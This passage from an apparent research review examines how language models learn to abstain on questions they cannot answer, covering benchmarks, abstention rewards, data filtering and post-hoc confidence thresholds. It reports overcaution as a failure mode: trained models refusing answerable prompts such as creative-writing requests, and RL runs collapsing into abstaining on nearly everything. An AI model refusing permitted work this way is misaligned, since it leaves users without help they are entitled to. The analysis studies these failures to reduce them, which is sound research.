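All the people in these experiments were real, so any conclusion about invented names is an inference. A model has no associations with a well-made invented name, so its answer should resemble a blind guess. I expect training on invented names to work for questions about obscure people but do little to reduce errors about famous ones. This fits PhantomBench, where abstention on invented names tracked abstention on rare real names much more closely than abstention on common ones. It also fits the gains in FActScore from HypoTermInstruct, which were under one point.

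Names made from familiar words may be an exception. A model has many associations with both words in "hemophilia lymphoma", so its answer could resemble an association error. Nobody appears to have tested this. A test would repeat the experiment with invented names as the refusal examples, then measure refusals separately for blind guesses, association errors and correct answers.

A training set made from the model's own failures includes both types of error, but a random sample of Llama's failures would be about 84% blind guesses. The builder could add more questions about famous people, but the 33% result suggests that a model learns little from them. Mixing the types can also make blind guesses harder to detect. When Cheang and colleagues trained their classifiers on both, the score for detecting blind guesses fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. For errors about famous people, they recommend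 outside checks such as retrieval. Reasoning before answering may also help, since Calderon and colleagues found that it often recovers facts that a model has encoded but fails to recall directly.

### Which unanswerable questions models recognise

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, compared abstention across different kinds of question. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and built a benchmark of 20, some of them altered versions of standard tests, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups:

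- the answer is unknown to everyone;
- the question has a false premise;
- the model's information may be out of date;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background text leaves out something essential;
- the user's meaning is unclear.

For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram is missing background if it leaves out the dog's weight.

The models did well only on questions with unknown answers, abstaining almost every time on one set of these. They almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Larger models were hardly better, since Llama 3.1 abstained at about the same average rate with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results don't describe current systems.

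One kind of example doesn't seem to substitute for another. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models after each stage of post-training and found that SFT and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question. But SFT made it much worse on questions with missing background, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. Abstain-R1 also improved unevenly, with large gains on questions about entities and almost none on exam questions.

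None of AbstentionBench's six groups covers ordinary facts that other people know but the model has not learned, such as Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. A model could score well on the benchmark and still invent answers to questions about such facts.

### Reasoning and the reward for guessing

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, and compared each with the instruction-tuned model it came from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%, and abstention fell even in maths and science, where these models are strongest. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

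The models often detected the problem. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, but they still ended with a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model do so, without causing many more needless abstentions. This suggests that the failure comes partly from the training, which rewarded only correct final answers.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed that reward. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems, none labelled "unknown". A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns an amount c between them. The model's own attempts during training determine which problems count as too hard.

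Ordinary RL often fails with this reward because the model starts abstaining on everything. As correct answers become rarer, they affect training less, and the model cannot recover. With c = 0.4, the 1.7B model ended up abstaining on every training problem. This may also explain why the search agent in *To Answer or to Abstain* refused 99.9% of the time.

Arora and colleagues instead maximise the following quantity for each problem:

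(1 − c) × log P(correct) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so the first term keeps encouraging correct answers even when they are very rare. Suppose c is 0.4 and the model responds to a problem 32 times, giving 1 correct answer, 27 abstentions and 4 wrong answers. The table shows how strongly each method would encourage or discourage each response, using the researchers' smoothing constant for language models. Only the signs and the relative sizes within a column matter.

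| Response | Ordinary RL | New method |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +0.63 | +0.292 |
| Each abstention | +0.03 | −0.008 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.37 | −0.021 |

Ordinary RL encourages all 27 abstentions. The new method slightly discourages them because the model can sometimes solve this problem. If none of the 32 responses were correct, the new method would also encourage abstaining.

A single model learned five levels of caution, each with its own value of c and instruction. At c = 0 the instruction is to attempt every problem, and at c = 0.8 it is "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious setting reduced the 4B model's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and its correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points, so the model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems.

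This is good evidence that a model can learn, without any constructed questions, to abstain on real questions it would get wrong. The model sometimes gave a sensible reason for abstaining. In one problem about marbles, it worked out that two whole numbers had to multiply to 5/3, concluded that it had probably made a mistake, and abstained. But the same training may work less well on facts, because a wrong birthday usually shows no visible sign of error, unlike a wrong step in a long calculation.

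Arora and colleagues tested the maths-trained 4B model on AbstentionBench to see whether its tendency to abstain transferred. Its average F1 score was 0.472 at c = 0.2 and 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B. They call this hints of generalisation, which seems about right. If half of a test's questions call for abstention, a model that always abstains gets an F1 score of 0.667. The share varies between the 20 datasets, but a score of 0.677 alone can't show that the model is good at telling which questions call for abstention.

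### Removing what the model can't recall

Recall Rewrite, the method from *Stick to What You Know*, also uses no invented names or false premises. Becker and colleagues applied it to 3,468 ordinary requests with human-written answers. For each factual claim in an answer, a larger model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. The claim stayed in the training data if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims passed.

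Qwen 3 4B declined about half of the 500 biographies after this training and almost none after ordinary SFT. Nearly all of the new refusals were for people about whom the model had made false claims after ordinary SFT. This is more direct evidence about real gaps in knowledge than any benchmark of unanswerable questions provides.

The model also refused prompts it should have answered. On WildHalu, a set of 500 entities of many kinds, some of its refusals were about well-known entities. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing, which didn't require recalling facts.

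The same model did better on questions containing invented names. The table shows the share of questions the model refused in two parts of UnknownBench. I calculated the figures for answerable questions from the published precision and recall.

| Test set | Type of question | Ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | Unanswerable | 44% | 66% |
| NEC | Answerable | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | Unanswerable | 51% | 79% |
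| RefuNQ | Answerable | 24% | 47% |

On both sets, refusals rose more for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. Some of the 47% are justified refusals, because the questions are real Google queries and a 4B model can't answer many of them. Training on real gaps in knowledge also taught the model to say "I don't know" about invented names. Training on invented names may not transfer as well to real gaps, but the result is consistent with both triggering the same signal.

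### Leaving the decision outside the model

Developers may not need to train a model to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). RL first trains the model to answer every question as accurately as it can, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A separate program then estimates how likely each answer is to be correct and withholds it if the estimate is below a threshold. The best estimator overall was a probe of the model's activations, trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

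A fair comparison requires models to answer the same number of questions, because any model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. For each abstention-trained model, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that TAPS answered the same share of questions as that model. They then compared the error rates among the answers.

They also separated two ways of lowering that error rate. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. It then abstains on 30, of which 24 would have been wrong, so 26 of the remaining 70 answers are wrong, or 37%. If training also corrects five of those 26, the error rate falls to 30%, although the model is no better at choosing when to abstain. In general, the error rate is

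r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

where r₀ is the original error rate, c is the share of questions answered, A is the net number of answers corrected divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of abstentions that prevented an error. In the example, c is 0.7, A is 5/70 and D is 24/30.

The researchers used this formula to study TruthRL, an RL method that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Its D averaged 84.3%. Semantic entropy, an estimator that checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, reached 84.6% on the same models without training. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers rather than from choosing more accurately when to abstain.

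The main experiment tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), which the models had to answer from memory. The table shows average error rates with a probe as the estimator. Each row compares methods that answered the same share of questions.

| Abstention training | Its error rate | Probe alone | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
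| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, another RL method | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning is the only one of the three that uses questions labelled as unknown, and even the original model with a probe made fewer errors than R-Tuning did. This is strong evidence against relying on R-Tuning alone for factual questions. TruthRL came much closer to TAPS. Across three versions of TruthRL's reward, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, but most of TAPS's advantage came from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, its average error rate was slightly higher than TruthRL's.

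TAPS also lets a developer change how cautious a system is by moving the threshold. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed the share of questions it answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. Training can also allow such control, as Arora and colleagues' five instructions show.

Their maths experiments seem to contradict the case for a separate threshold. Their method did better than a model trained to state its confidence, whose answers they withheld when that confidence fell below a threshold. But they tested that model at step 800 of training, and its accuracy on AIME had peaked around step 400 and then declined. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from worse answers, which is the confusion that Zhang and colleagues' formula exposes. A better test would put a probe on a model trained only for accuracy on the same maths problems.

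A threshold can't replace every kind of unknown example. It only blocks answers, so it can't make the model say that a treaty has no boiling point or ask for the dog's weight. The TAPS experiments used only answerable questions, so they don't show how well a threshold handles invented names or false premises. Many confident errors about famous people would probably pass the threshold, since Cheang and colleagues found that probes are poor at separating association errors from correct answers.

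### Abstention in released models

Becker and colleagues also ran their biography test on released models, which now often decline to write about people they have learned little about. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B declined to write 243 of the 500 biographies, and Wikipedia supported 60.5% of the claims in the others.

For OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the developers published a version from each stage of post-training:

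| Stage | Biographies declined | Claims supported in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 30.7% |
| Preference training | 200 | 45.7% |
| RL | 229 | 51.8% |

Most of the change came from preference training. RL made the model slightly more cautious, whereas in Tülu 3 it reduced abstention. The two results come from different models and tests, but they show that RL doesn't always make a model guess more.

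Commercial models don't necessarily abstain more, as GPT-5.6 Luna's many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience show.
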